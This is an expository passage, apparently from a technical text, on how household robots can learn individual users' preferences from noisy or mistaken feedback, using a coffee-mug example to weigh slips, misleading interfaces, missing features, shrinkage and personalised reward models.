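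Said and Bellogín also looked for inconsistent users without asking anyone to rate the same film twice. They call a user coherent if the user gives similar ratings to films that share a feature, such as genre. Recommenders made smaller errors for more coherent users. But someone who loves ghost stories and hates gore will count as incoherent if the system only records "horror", however carefully they rate. Said and Bellogín could check their measure against repeated ratings in only one dataset.

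### Asking robot users the same question twice

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on judgments of robots. Forty-two people each compared 105 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans, and saw ten of the pairs a second time. Those who used a plain interface with two videos side by side repeated their answer 79% of the time. The others, whose interface also marked key moments such as collisions and pointed out what was unusual about each trip, did so 89% of the time.

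A designer can turn agreement into an error rate. Suppose a user slips with probability ε on every question, whichever trip is better, and each slip is independent of the last. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement a is

a = (1 − ε)² + ε²

and solving for the error rate gives

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 70% implies an error rate of about 18%. The 79% and 89% agreement that Lyu and colleagues found imply error rates of about 12% and 6%.

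These error rates are averages, and the formula can underestimate them when a user makes more mistakes on some questions than on others. If a user never slips on half the questions and guesses on the other half, the agreement is 75%. The formula then gives an error rate of 15%, but the true average is 25%. Ten repeats also give only a rough estimate for one person. Someone who gives the same answer on seven of ten could, at 95% confidence, have an error rate of 4% or be guessing every time. A manufacturer can measure the error rate of an interface this way, but a robot can't learn much about its own user's error rate during setup.

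It is also easier to get consistent answers from users than correct ones. Users may remember and repeat what they answered a few minutes earlier. The enhanced interface's highlights may have steered people toward the same feature both times, whether or not they cared about it. That interface also took 39% more time. The two groups reported similar confidence even though their consistency differed, and Lyu and colleagues suspect overconfidence. Asking users how sure they are may therefore not help much.

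### When the screen changes the answer

The formula fails if something other than chance differs between the two answers. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) had 31 people judge the same 25 pairs of robot trips in three ways: in a virtual-reality headset, in an overhead video and in a first-person video from the viewpoint of someone standing nearby. Judgments made in the headset agreed with those from the overhead video 69.2% of the time and with those from the first-person video 68.6% of the time. Judgments from the two videos agreed 67.0% of the time.

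Several combinations of slips and interface effects produce the same 70%, so these figures don't show that the error rate is 18% or a little more.

| Slips within one view | Pairs on which the view changes the person's judgment | Agreement between views |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0% | 70% |
| 10% | 19% | 70% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% |

The experiment can't distinguish between these rows because nobody judged a pair twice in the same view. If the first row is right, a designer can cut the error rate from 18% to about 9% by asking three times and taking the majority answer. If the last row is right, users will give the same answer all three times, and the designer has to fix the view instead.

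There is some evidence that the interface affected people's choices. When their choices differed between the two views, people tended to prefer shorter and straighter trips on the screen than in the headset, and sometimes trips that passed closer to the person. Slips that were equally likely in either direction would not produce this pattern, though de Heuvel and colleagues did not test it for statistical significance. They then trained a robot on the labels from each view. On average, the robot trained on the headset labels came no closer to the person than 1.33 meters, compared with 1.20 meters for the one trained on labels from the overhead view on the screen. Another training run might produce a different gap, but designers who collect labels on phones should at least consider that the display may partly determine how much clearance the robot keeps.

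### When the robot changes the answer

How people correct a robot also depends on its record and its looks. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that put colored shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for some participants and 25% for the others. Participants missed 11.3% of the needed corrections with the poor robot and 2.8% with the good one. When no correction was needed, they still corrected the poor robot in 2.0% of trials and the good one in 9.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard.

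The direction of this effect is doubtful, however, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The poor robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 trials. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, about 5.4 went uncorrected. With only 64 trials in all, that is at least 8.5% of the uncorrected trials, but the paper gives 4.1%. Swapping the labels "good" and "poor" throughout would make the numbers roughly consistent but would also reverse the finding. Either way, people seem to correct good and bad robots differently, so a lack of correction may mean something different once a robot has improved.

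There is less evidence on how a robot's looks affect the feedback people give it. In a pilot study with 14 people, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) gave a robot either a cute face or a plain one. Participants pressed a key for praise or criticism while watching two good and two bad attempts at a task. They gave 2.65 times as much praise as criticism to the cute robot and 1.71 times as much to the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.061). They praised both robots more than they criticized them even though half the attempts failed, which fits earlier findings that people praise robots too readily.

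Eggers and colleagues propose randomly turning some of a user's praise into criticism when the user praises bad actions too often. Their program uses the true reward to identify bad actions. A household robot has no such reward, and without it the same rule would turn some of a user's sincere praise for unusual behavior into criticism.

### Kinds of labeling error

Researchers often test learning methods on simulated people, whose true preferences are known. Lee, Smith and colleagues built a standard set of these simulated people in *B-Pref* (2021). Later work has reused this set, including *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy labels.

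| Simulated person | How it answers | Mug example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the trip with the higher reward | The ideal user |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 | Slips mostly when the trips are similar |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | Taps the wrong clip, however different the trips |
| Myopic | Gives the end of a clip the most weight | Forgets the close pass in the middle |
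| Skip | Declines if both trips are poor | Both trips spill coffee |
| Equal | Calls similar trips equally good | 20 cm and 21 cm |

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. Both did fairly well with the oracle and with people who skipped questions or declared ties, but they often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken people. On a hard walking task, skipping and declaring ties helped even more than perfect answers. A "no difference" button therefore does little harm to learning and may keep the robot from learning a preference that doesn't exist.

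The myopic person makes a systematic mistake by giving too little weight to the earlier parts of a clip. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, so if the mug passes the laptop 25 steps before the end, that moment counts only 7% as much as the last step. This person will pick the same wrong clip every time, so their choices will look consistent. Ending the clip just after the mug passes the laptop would help.

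The difference between the stochastic and the mistaken person also matters when the robot interprets a label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, nobody careful would ever confuse two very different trips. Take a robot that assumes β = 3 and wonders whether its user values a centimeter at 1.1 or 0.9. If the user picks a trip at 15 centimeters over one at 40, the odds in favor of 0.9 rise by a factor of about 1,800. But fingers slip on easy questions too. The designer can allow for this by mixing a constant slip rate ε into the formula:

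P(A over B) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · P_BT(A over B)

where P_BT is the Bradley–Terry probability. With ε = 6%, the same tap raises the odds by a factor of about 16. No single label can then move the robot further than that, whatever β it assumes.

### Weighing an odd label

Suppose a robot offers trips at 20 and 30 centimeters, both outside the safety limit. Suppose also that 3% of users prefer the 20-centimeter trip and choose it 94% of the time, while everyone else chooses it by mistake 6% of the time.

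Of 1,000 users, 30 want the nearer trip, and about 28 of them pick it. The other 970 include about 58 who pick it by accident. So of the 86 people who chose the nearer trip, only a third meant it. In general, after n such choices, the odds that the wish is real are

(0.03 / 0.97) × (0.94 / 0.06)ⁿ

The table gives the corresponding probabilities, along with those for the higher error rates found above.

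| Times the user picks the nearer trip | 6% slips | 12% slips | 18% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 18% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% | 39% |
| 3 | 99% | 92% | 75% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99% | 93% |

Two more questions nearly remove the robot's doubt with the better interface, but even three more leave some doubt with the worst one. Opposite answers cancel out, so if a user picks the nearer trip twice and the wider trip once, the robot's estimate is 33%, the same as if it had asked once and the user had picked the nearer trip.

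The calculation treats every answer as independent evidence. But three taps made within ten seconds while a child is pulling at the user's sleeve share one cause, so they should count as little more than one. The robot should ask again on another day.

### Why repetition can't expose a systematic mistake

So far the robot has considered only two explanations, a real wish and a slip. Now suppose that another 2% of users see misleading clips and also pick the nearer trip 94% of the time.

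| Times the user picks the nearer trip | Real wish | Misleading clips | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2% | 95% |
| 1 | 27% | 18% | 55% |
| 2 | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | under 0.1% |

Repeated answers rule out a slip, but they don't help the robot tell a real wish from the answer of a user misled by a clip. The odds of a real wish to a misled user stay at three to two however many times the user gives the same answer. A robot that didn't consider misleading clips as a possible explanation would have reported 99% confidence that the wish was real after three answers.

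To tell an unusual preference from a mistake, the robot needs a question that a user with the preference and a misled user would answer differently. Suppose it shows the trips from above, where anyone can see which is nearer and which is wider, and a misled user now picks the wider trip 94% of the time. If a user who has picked the nearer trip three times picks it again, the probability that they really want it rises from 60% to 96%. If they switch, the probability that the earlier clips misled them rises to 90%. Repeating the original question could not separate the two explanations this well, however many times the robot asked it.

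The 2% is a guess, and manufacturers will rarely know such a figure. The new angle may also mislead people in its own way, as the headset experiment suggests. The safest check is probably to make both trips on the real desk, with a lid on the mug, and then ask the user.

### Feedback that the robot's features cannot explain

A robot can also misread a real preference because it has no feature for what the user cares about. The user with the bad shoulder cares about reach, but a robot that measures only clearance and time will infer that the user likes coffee to be carried near laptops.

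In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimates β together with the feature weights. If some set of weights explains what the person did, the best estimate of β is high. If the person's actions look random under every set of weights, β is low for all of them, which suggests that a feature is missing.

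In their example, a robot arm moved a cup from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup low gave the right weights and a high β. A real person's slightly clumsy demonstration also gave the right weights, but with a moderate β. When the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for, the probability spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

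For a push on a moving arm, the robot needs a faster estimate. It compares the person's push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here k is the number of directions in which a person can push, and λ is how much people mind the effort. In the mug example, suppose k = 3, λ = 1, and the robot models only clearance. One user pushes the mug toward the laptop with a force of 1 and drifts sideways by 0.3. The wasted effort is 0.3² = 0.09, so β is about 17. The user with the bad shoulder pulls the mug toward themselves with a force of 3, which also happens to move it toward the laptop with a force of 1. The wasted effort is 3² = 9, so β is about 0.17, and the robot should conclude that this pull was probably about something other than the laptop.

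The robot then converts β into a probability that its features explain the push, and scales its learning by that probability. At 10%, it changes its weights about a tenth as much as usual. In one of the paper's examples, a person pushes the arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot's only feature is height above the table. An ordinary learner learns a false preference about height and begins to move erratically. With the new method, the robot largely ignores the push, though Bobu and colleagues point out that it still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright.

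They suggest several responses to unexplained feedback. A robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask, while an assistive robot might ignore the correction. Ignoring corrections seems like a poor default in a home. Someone with a tremor will push the robot inefficiently no matter what they want it to do, so a robot that learned what a clear push feels like from steadier people might routinely ignore this user's corrections.

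The method can also miss the problem entirely. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot's existing features may explain a person's feedback fairly well even when the person wants something else, and that this happens more often as the robot's model becomes more flexible. In the example of the two trips on the desk, a weight of 0.9 explains the nearer choice perfectly, so the method detects no problem.

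A change of context can reveal a preference that the robot has no feature for. Suppose the user with the bad shoulder moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, so that the wide route is now within reach. The user picks the nearer route before the move and the wider route after it. At β = 3 and a difference of 1 point, a weight of either 1.1 or 0.9 predicts one answer correctly and the other incorrectly. Either weight gives this pair of answers a probability of 4.5%, compared with 25% under random choice. If the user answers both questions the same way again, the four answers are about 31 times as likely under random choice as under either weight. With a feature for reach, the robot could give each pair a probability of about 91%.

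### Asking in a different way

The checks differ in what they can detect, so it helps to work out in advance what each kind of user would do.

| Check | User who slipped | User with misleading clips | User with a bad shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on another day | Usually picks the wider trip | Picks the nearer trip | Picks the nearer trip |
| "Which trip would bother you more?" | Usually the nearer one | The wider one | The wider one |
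| Both trips made on the real desk | Picks the wider trip | Picks the wider trip | Picks the nearer trip |
| Laptop moved to the other side | Picks the wider trip | Picks the nearer trip | Picks the wider trip |
| "What is better about this one?" | "I meant the other one" | "It stays away from the laptop" | "I can reach it" |

Rephrasing the question catches a user who misread it or who always taps the left-hand clip, but not one who was misled by the clips. Asking for a reason is the only check in the table that could distinguish all three users at once. Engineers can also learn from the answer which feature is missing.

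Giving reasons helps users too. Before building their interface, Lyu and colleagues had 12 people label robot videos, then explain their choices while watching a recording of the session. One participant had overlooked a can bumping the table. Another at first considered it essential that the robot not knock over cans, but cared less about this after seeing it pick up one it had knocked down. Counting his mistakes would not have revealed that he had applied different standards to his early and later labels.

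People can also invent reasons, and some will not want to discuss their health with an appliance. The robot could ask "Is the mug easier to take on this side?" and accept a plain yes. Every question also costs the user some patience. (How to choose questions is covered under collecting feedback.)

### Acting while in doubt

After one odd label, the robot is 33% sure that the user wants the nearer route, and it still has to deliver the coffee. Its choice should depend on how bad each error would be. If the user has the bad shoulder, taking the 30-centimeter route instead of the 20-centimeter one loses 20 points. If the user slipped, taking the 20-centimeter route loses 1 point. The expected loss is 0.33 × 20 = 6.6 points for the 30-centimeter route and 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 points for the 20-centimeter one, so the robot should try the nearer route at once. The same holds whenever the wish is more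 than about 5% likely, provided that an odd choice usually reflects a need this strong.

The robot needs more evidence in the opposite case, where acting on a wrong guess is worse than doing nothing. For example, a user may seem to want the robot to pour away any half-full mug it finds. If the robot leaves a mug the user wanted emptied, the user loses 1 point, but if it pours away coffee they were still drinking, they lose 20. The robot should wait until it is more than 95% sure that the user wants the mug emptied, which takes three sightings instead of one. Requiring the same number of confirmations for every preference would make the robot too slow in the first case and too hasty in the second.

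In either case, the robot should continue to store 33% after it acts, and should not record the nearer trip as a settled preference on the basis of one tap.

Some methods build caution into the reward itself. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value μ of an action by a measure of doubt:

J = μ / (1 + λ(α·σ_m + β·σ_h))

Here σ_m is the disagreement among several copies of the robot's model, σ_h is the disagreement among the people who rated the action, and λ, α and β set how much each counts. (This β is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) The robot picks the action with the highest J.

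Singha tested this in a small grid world with a goal worth 10 points and traps that paid a misleading reward. The ratings came from three simulated annotators. In the largest grid, visits to the traps fell by 93.6% compared with a standard learner. The average reward also fell, from about 166 to 1.2. Singha regards this as intended, since most of the standard learner's reward came from the traps. But with a goal worth 10, an average of 1.2 suggests that the cautious agent rarely reached the goal, so it may have avoided the traps partly by doing less of the task.

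Dividing by doubt has another weakness for a robot whose rewards have no natural zero. Suppose the near trip scores 5 points with a doubt of 2, the wide trip scores 4 with a doubt of 0.2, and the formula divides each score by 1 plus the doubt. The near trip gets 1.7 and the wide trip 3.3, so the robot takes the wide one. Subtracting 10 points from both original scores doesn't change the user's preferences, but the near trip then gets −1.7 and the wide trip −5, so the robot takes the near one. Dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so more doubt raises the score. Singha's proof that more doubt always lowers the score covers only positive values. Subtracting the doubt from the score avoids the problem, although Singha prefers division because it gives a more stable learning signal.

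Neither version detects a systematic mistake. A user who makes the same error every time produces no disagreement among the ratings, so the robot applies no discount. If the ratings come from different people, disagreement may only mean that their tastes differ, and the robot will discount the options that only a minority wants.

### Deleting odd labels

Developers who clean their data face a similar problem on a larger scale. If they deleted every choice of the nearer trip by the same 1,000 users as noise, they would remove 58 slips and 28 sincere answers, which are 6% of the majority's labels and 94% of the minority's.

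Such a filter can appear to work without improving the robot for any user. A model that predicts the wider trip for everybody matches 91% of the original labels and 100% of the filtered ones. Al Jurdi and colleagues propose comparing noise filters with random deletion of ratings, which would show whether a filter does more than remove ratings at random. The comparison has to use unfiltered test data, on which both methods would score 91% in this case. The filter would appear better if it were tested on data it had cleaned. A score on unfiltered labels still can't show whether the robot serves the minority well, so the developer should also report results separately for users who have confirmed an unusual wish.

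Asking again is a gentler filter. If the robots put the question twice more to the 86 users who chose the nearer trip, about 25 of the 30 with a real wish will have chosen it all three times, compared with about 0.2 of the other 970. This takes 172 extra questions across 1,000 homes. It will not remove systematic mistakes, and it loses five of the 30 sincere users to their own slips, so the developer should keep the remaining labels with a low weight instead of deleting them. (Wrong labels also affect shared and individual policies differently, as covered under choosing between them.)

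Deletion does further damage when the developer uses the cleaned data to set expectations for the next user. The 3% in the Bayesian test usually comes from earlier users. If filtering reduces it to 0.1%, and a new user with a bad shoulder picks the nearer trip three times, the robot's confidence that the preference is real reaches 79% instead of 99%. If filtering reduces it to zero, the robot's confidence stays at zero no matter how many answers the user gives.

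## Starting from what other users wanted

A robot's estimate that 3% of users prefer the nearer trip can only come from other homes. Data from those homes can also give the robot a first guess about most other preferences, which it adjusts as its own user gives feedback. The simplest method is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate for one user toward the population average, more strongly when that user's data are sparse or noisy.

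### A weighted average

Suppose the distance users want between the mug and the laptop averages 30 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters. A user can correct the robot by pushing its arm to the distance they want. People do this clumsily, so the error in a single correction has a standard deviation of 20 centimeters.

If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the best estimate weights each piece of information by one over its variance. The population average gets a weight of 1/10² and each correction gets 1/20², so the average counts as much as four corrections. After n corrections that average x centimeters, the robot's estimate is

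estimate = (n·x + 4·30) / (n + 4)

| Corrections | Their average | Weight on this user | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 20% | 24 cm |
| 4 | 10 cm | 50% | 20 cm |
| 16 | 10 cm | 80% | 14 cm |

In the top row, the user bumped the arm by mistake. A robot that relied on this correction alone would go to the 15-centimeter safety limit, but shrinkage moves it only from 30 to 24 centimeters. In the bottom row, the estimate falls below the limit, so the robot uses 15 centimeters instead.

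Shrinkage works well against random errors, which mostly cancel before the robot gives the user's corrections much weight. It only delays the effect of a systematic mistake. A user who watches through a badly placed camera and always corrects toward 10 centimeters ends up with the same 14 centimeters as a user who actually wants 10.

The manufacturer also has to estimate how much users differ, which it can't observe directly. If each user makes four corrections, the users' averages will have a variance of 10² + 20²/4 = 200, half of which is error. The manufacturer can estimate that error from how much each user's own corrections vary, then subtract it to find the real differences between users. Suppose a user's first four corrections average 10 centimeters. If the manufacturer estimates that users differ by 5 centimeters, the robot will calculate that this user wants 26. If the manufacturer's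 estimate is 20, the robot will calculate 14, so it will keep only the minimum of 15. Deleting odd labels before estimating the differences would make them seem too small.

The average can be wrong as well. If the same app shows everybody the same misleading clips, their errors will not cancel out, and shrinkage will pull the robot's estimates for new users toward a mistake those users haven't made.

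### Who pays for shrinkage

After four corrections, shrinkage reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error across all users from 10 centimeters to 7.1, but the benefit is uneven, as the table shows for two users.

| Corrections | Typical error without shrinkage | With shrinkage, user wants 25 cm | With shrinkage, user wants 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cm | 5.7 cm | 20.4 cm |
| 4 | 10 cm | 5.6 cm | 13.5 cm |
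| 16 | 5 cm | 4.1 cm | 6.4 cm |

After four corrections, the robot's estimate for the user who wants 5 centimeters averages 17.5 centimeters. Shrinkage improves the estimate for everyone who wants between about 13 and 47 centimeters, or 92% of users, and worsens it for the rest. More corrections reduce the loss for the user who wants 5 centimeters but never quite eliminate it.

With an open mug, this user can't have less than 15 centimeters anyway. But if a lid lowers the minimum to 5 centimeters, the difference between 5 and 17.5 may determine whether they can reach their coffee.

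A designer can reduce this harm by limiting how far other users' preferences can move the estimate from the user's own average. With a limit of 5 centimeters, the typical error after four corrections falls from 13.5 to 10.8 centimeters for the user with the bad shoulder, who wants 5 centimeters, and rises from 5.6 to 7.2 for the user who wants 25. The user with the bad shoulder loses 2 points per centimeter of error and most others lose 0.1, so the limit seems worthwhile even if only one user in twenty has such a strong need.

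### When users come in groups

The formula assumes that users' preferences follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that 80% of users want exactly 35 centimeters and 20% want 10, because they have trouble reaching. The mean is still 30 and the standard deviation still 10, so after four corrections averaging 10 centimeters the formula still gives 20, which nobody wants. A robot that accounted for the two groups would calculate an 85% probability that this user wants 10.

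Some evidence from text models suggests that the shape of the population matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes users with a mixture of bell curves. Replacing the mixture with a single standard curve worsened results on every dataset.

A manufacturer will rarely know in advance what groups its users fall into. Users differ in several ways, including how far they can reach, where they keep their plates and how much noise they tolerate, so the robot has to learn from the data which differences matter.

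### Variational preference learning

Poddar and colleagues replace the single distance with a user latent, a short list of numbers that a model infers from a user's labels. In their robot simulations the list had 8, 16 or 32 numbers, none of which needs a name. For training, the developer must know which labels came from the same person, but not that person's age or health. The method, variational preference learning, works like this:

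1. A neural network called the encoder reads a few of one user's labeled pairs. For each number in the latent, it returns a best guess and a measure of doubt.
2. The model draws a latent z from that range. Another network scores behavior with a reward r(s, z), where s is the situation, so the same trip can score differently for different users. The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores into predicted choices.
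3. Training adjusts both networks to predict the labels well, but subtracts a penalty when the encoder's guess about a user moves far from a common starting distribution, the prior. This penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, acts much like shrinkage. A user's latent stays near the typical one unless the labels give a good reason to move it.
4. The developer trains one policy that takes z as an input, using many latents drawn from the prior.
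5. In a new home, the user answers a few questions, the encoder infers z, and the policy acts on it. The robot doesn't have to retrain anything.

Before step 4, the developer has to put different users' rewards on a similar scale. For example, the learned reward for trips at 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimeters might rise from each distance to the next by 1 point for one user and 10 points for another. A policy trained on both would mostly learn to please the second user, whose numbers are larger. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average predicted chance that the user prefers that option to the others. For the 40-centimeter trip, this is 85% for the first user and nearly 100% for the second. For the 10-centimeter trip, it is 15% and almost 0%. The second user's range of rewards is now 1.4 times as wide as the first's, instead of ten times.

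This scaling improved the simulated policies, but the new scores can't show that one person's need is twenty times as strong as another's, so designers should not use them to weigh a user's wish against a risk.

The encoder's uncertainty also helps the robot choose its questions. Poddar and colleagues sample many possible sets of questions, calculate how each pattern of answers would change the latent, and pick the set that should reduce the uncertainty most. In their simulations, the robot performed as well with about half as many questions. For example, it would not ask whether the user minds spilled coffee, because everybody gives the same answer.

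### Bowls, boxes and flipped labels

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks that resemble housework. In one, a robot had to take a bowl to one of five places, such as the desk or the sofa, and each simulated user ranked the places differently. With a single shared reward function, the robot took the bowl to the desk, the majority's favorite, for everyone. Variational preference learning usually found each user's favorite, and it did much better than the alternatives even with 100 users. In another task, a robot put away kitchen utensils for users who sorted them either by material or by function. With enough questions, variational preference learning matched every user. With few questions, it sometimes asked only about objects that both kinds of user would put in the same place. In the third task, a robot arm had to move a box to the user's preferred spot of two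 on a table. The other methods could not adapt to the user and picked a spot at random.

For the bowl and the utensils, the robot made one decision about where to put the object, then used ready-made routines to move it. These tasks therefore test whether the model can recognize a user, but not whether it can learn how someone wants a mug carried.

The experiments tested wrong labels only on text, by randomly flipping some of a user's answers. With a quarter flipped, the method still predicted preferences better than the alternatives, and more answers per user made it more robust. With half flipped, the answers contained no information, and the method did no better than a shared reward function.

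Errors have a different effect when the user is wrong every time. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reversed every label from a simulated user. In a model that worked properly, the estimate of the latent changed sign, but its uncertainty stayed the same. So if a user thinks the robot is asking which trip to avoid, the model will infer the opposite of what they want, and be as confident as if they had understood the question.

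Kim and Kim also found models in which reversing the labels changed nothing. These models had stopped using the latent, a failure called posterior collapse, and effectively applied one reward function to everybody. They say this can happen when labels are sparse and the scoring network is powerful enough to predict them without the latent. A developer who looks only at average accuracy could easily miss this failure, so reversing a few users' labels would be a quick test before release.

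Sparse labels are a problem in other studies too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, report that per-user methods did worse than grouping similar users when labels were few and noisy (see choosing between them). *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) keeps each user's labels separate, as a manufacturer might do for privacy. To compensate for having little data per user, it combines the distributions inferred for other users into a prior for the new one.

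### Learning where to start

The robot could also learn a starting point from which it can adapt quickly. This is meta-learning, which means training on many users so that a model adapts to a new one from a few examples. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply it to language models and call their method Meta Reward Modeling. User i's reward is a weighted sum of base reward functions that all users share:

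r_i = w_i1·φ_1 + w_i2·φ_2

When the robot delivers a mug, one base function might favor clearance and the other quick deliveries within easy reach. Training determines the base functions, so they may not have such clear meanings. Only the weights differ between users. Cai and colleagues used two base functions, and adding more barely helped.

Training has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop simulates adapting to a new user. It starts from shared weights w_0 and takes one small step toward weights that better explain a tenth of that user's labels. The outer loop tests the new weights on the other nine tenths, then changes w_0 and the base functions so that the same small step would have worked better. The resulting w_0 may differ from the average user's weights, because it is chosen so that one step from it works well for many users.

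For example, a robot might have a single weight for clearance, which starts at 1 point per 10 centimeters. The user picks a trip at 20 centimeters over one at 30, a choice the model had given a 27% chance. With a step size of 0.5, the weight falls by 0.5 × 0.73 to 0.63, so the robot still prefers the wider trip. Two such labels would bring the weight to 0.27 and three to −0.10, at which point the robot prefers the nearer trip. The step size therefore has the same role as the relative variances in shrinkage. A larger step makes the robot follow the user's labels more closely, including the mistaken ones. Cai and colleagues learned the starting point but set the step size themselves.

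Cai and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of real people's choices. In PRISM, 1,287 people compared a language model's replies in about six conversations each. In the Reddit data, 40 people compared summaries of posts. For each of 20 random splits, Cai and colleagues trained on half the people and tested on everybody. The table shows how often each method predicted a new person's choice. The last two columns differ in how many labels each person in the training half provided.

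| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 labels | Reddit, 150 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward function | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| Separate weights, no learned start (LoRe) | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer text model | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

Most of the other methods used the older text model to represent the replies, so the fairest comparison is with the fourth row. On PRISM, the method was 0.7 percentage points more accurate than ignoring the individual, or about one more correct prediction in 140. When Cai and colleagues removed the learned starting point from their method, it had to personalize from each new person's few labels alone, and its accuracy for new people fell to 63.1%, lower than that of the shared reward function, which does not personalize.

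### Hard to learn or just noisy?

A method that improves the average may still neglect people with unusual wishes. Cai and colleagues try to prevent this by giving more weight to users whom the model still predicts poorly after its inner step. If L is the user's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts their remaining labels, the outer loop multiplies it by

1 / (1 + e^(−(L − τ)/γ))

where τ is the median loss among the users in the batch and γ is 0.5. With a median of 0.7, a user with a loss of 1.7 gets a weight of 0.88, and a user with a loss of 0.2 gets 0.27.

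They describe the hard-to-learn users as having "unique or inconsistent feedback". A household robot must treat these two cases differently. The user with the bad shoulder has a unique preference, and the robot should try harder to learn it. If another user taps at random, trying harder only teaches the model to imitate those taps.

Suppose both users have a loss of 0.9 per label. A model that had learned what the user with the bad shoulder wants could reduce this to 0.23, even with a 6% slip rate. No model can get below 0.69 for the user who taps at random, because that is the loss from predicting a coin toss. Training could therefore remove 0.67 from the first user's loss but only 0.21 from the second's, yet the formula gives both users the same weight.

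Research on classifying data suggests that giving more weight to poorly predicted data can do harm when some labels are wrong. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) flipped 20% of the labels in one large group. A method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss then trained only on that group and ignored the minority it was supposed to help. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports that a method that gives more weight to poorly predicted images found the minority when the labels were correct, but mainly picked out mislabeled images when some labels were wrong.

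*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) recommends looking at how far a model is from the best possible predictions for each group, rather than at its loss. A robot's developer could estimate this distance by asking some users the same questions twice, since how often they contradict themselves shows how much of the loss is unavoidable. Repeating questions doesn't expose mistakes that a user makes both times, so consistent but unusual labels also need the other checks, such as a trip on the real desk, before they get extra weight.

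In Cai and colleagues' results, the extra weight made little difference. Without it, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new people on PRISM fell from 37.9% to 37.2%, a drop smaller than the variation between splits. Focusing on only the hardest 10% of users in each batch reduced overall accuracy and didn't help the worst-predicted people. Noisy labels might explain this, though Cai and colleagues attribute it to neglecting the other users.

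Chance may also explain part of the low accuracy for the worst tenth. If a model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly, whoever made it, and each person had ten test questions, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. To learn whether a robot fails particular people, an assessor has to test the same people again.

### Learning from choices in the prompt

In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) use a language model that adapts to each user. The model reads the user's earlier choices in its prompt and is trained to favor the reply to a new question that this user would prefer. The reward is computed from how much more likely the trained model makes a reply than the original model did, so FSPO has no separate reward function. Singh and colleagues point out that N yes-or-no choices can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user. Eight taps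 on a phone can therefore separate at most 256 kinds, and fewer if some taps are mistakes.

Singh and colleagues generated more than a million labels from simulated users, each with a computer-written description. At first, many descriptions were too vague to produce consistent answers. When a description didn't settle a choice, a language model picked an answer at random and added a detail to the description that would produce the same answer next time. This reduced the unpredictability of the labels about as much as lowering a user's slip rate from 34% to 3%. They also discarded pairs of replies when the answer depended on their order. The model trained on these labels learned from users who were more consistent than most real ones.

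On general questions from 1,500 synthetic users, another language model chose the personalized reply over a standard one 82.6% of the time, compared with 67.3% for variational preference learning. When the personalized model first wrote a description of the user and then replied, its reply was chosen 90.3% of the time, almost as often as when it was given the true description (90.9%). A household robot could show its user such a description, and the user might notice at once a mistake like "Prefers hot drinks close to electronics."

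Singh and colleagues also tested replies to 11 questions with 50 real people. Participants preferred the personalized reply to the original model's reply 68% of the time, and to the reply of a model trained without personalization 72% of the time. This is good evidence that learning from synthetic users can help real ones. But the questions resembled requests for recommendations, and a bad travel tip is easier to ignore than a robot that carries coffee too close to a laptop.

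### Earlier work with robots and kitchens

Roboticists used other people's preferences to predict a user's own well before these text models. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015) collected preferences from more than 1,200 people on sorting toys into boxes and groceries onto shelves. Collaborative filtering predicts a person's missing answers from those of people who answered similarly, as film recommenders do. If a user keeps tea with coffee, the robot can predict where the sugar goes. The method predicted people's arrangements accurately, and the researchers demonstrated it on a real service robot.

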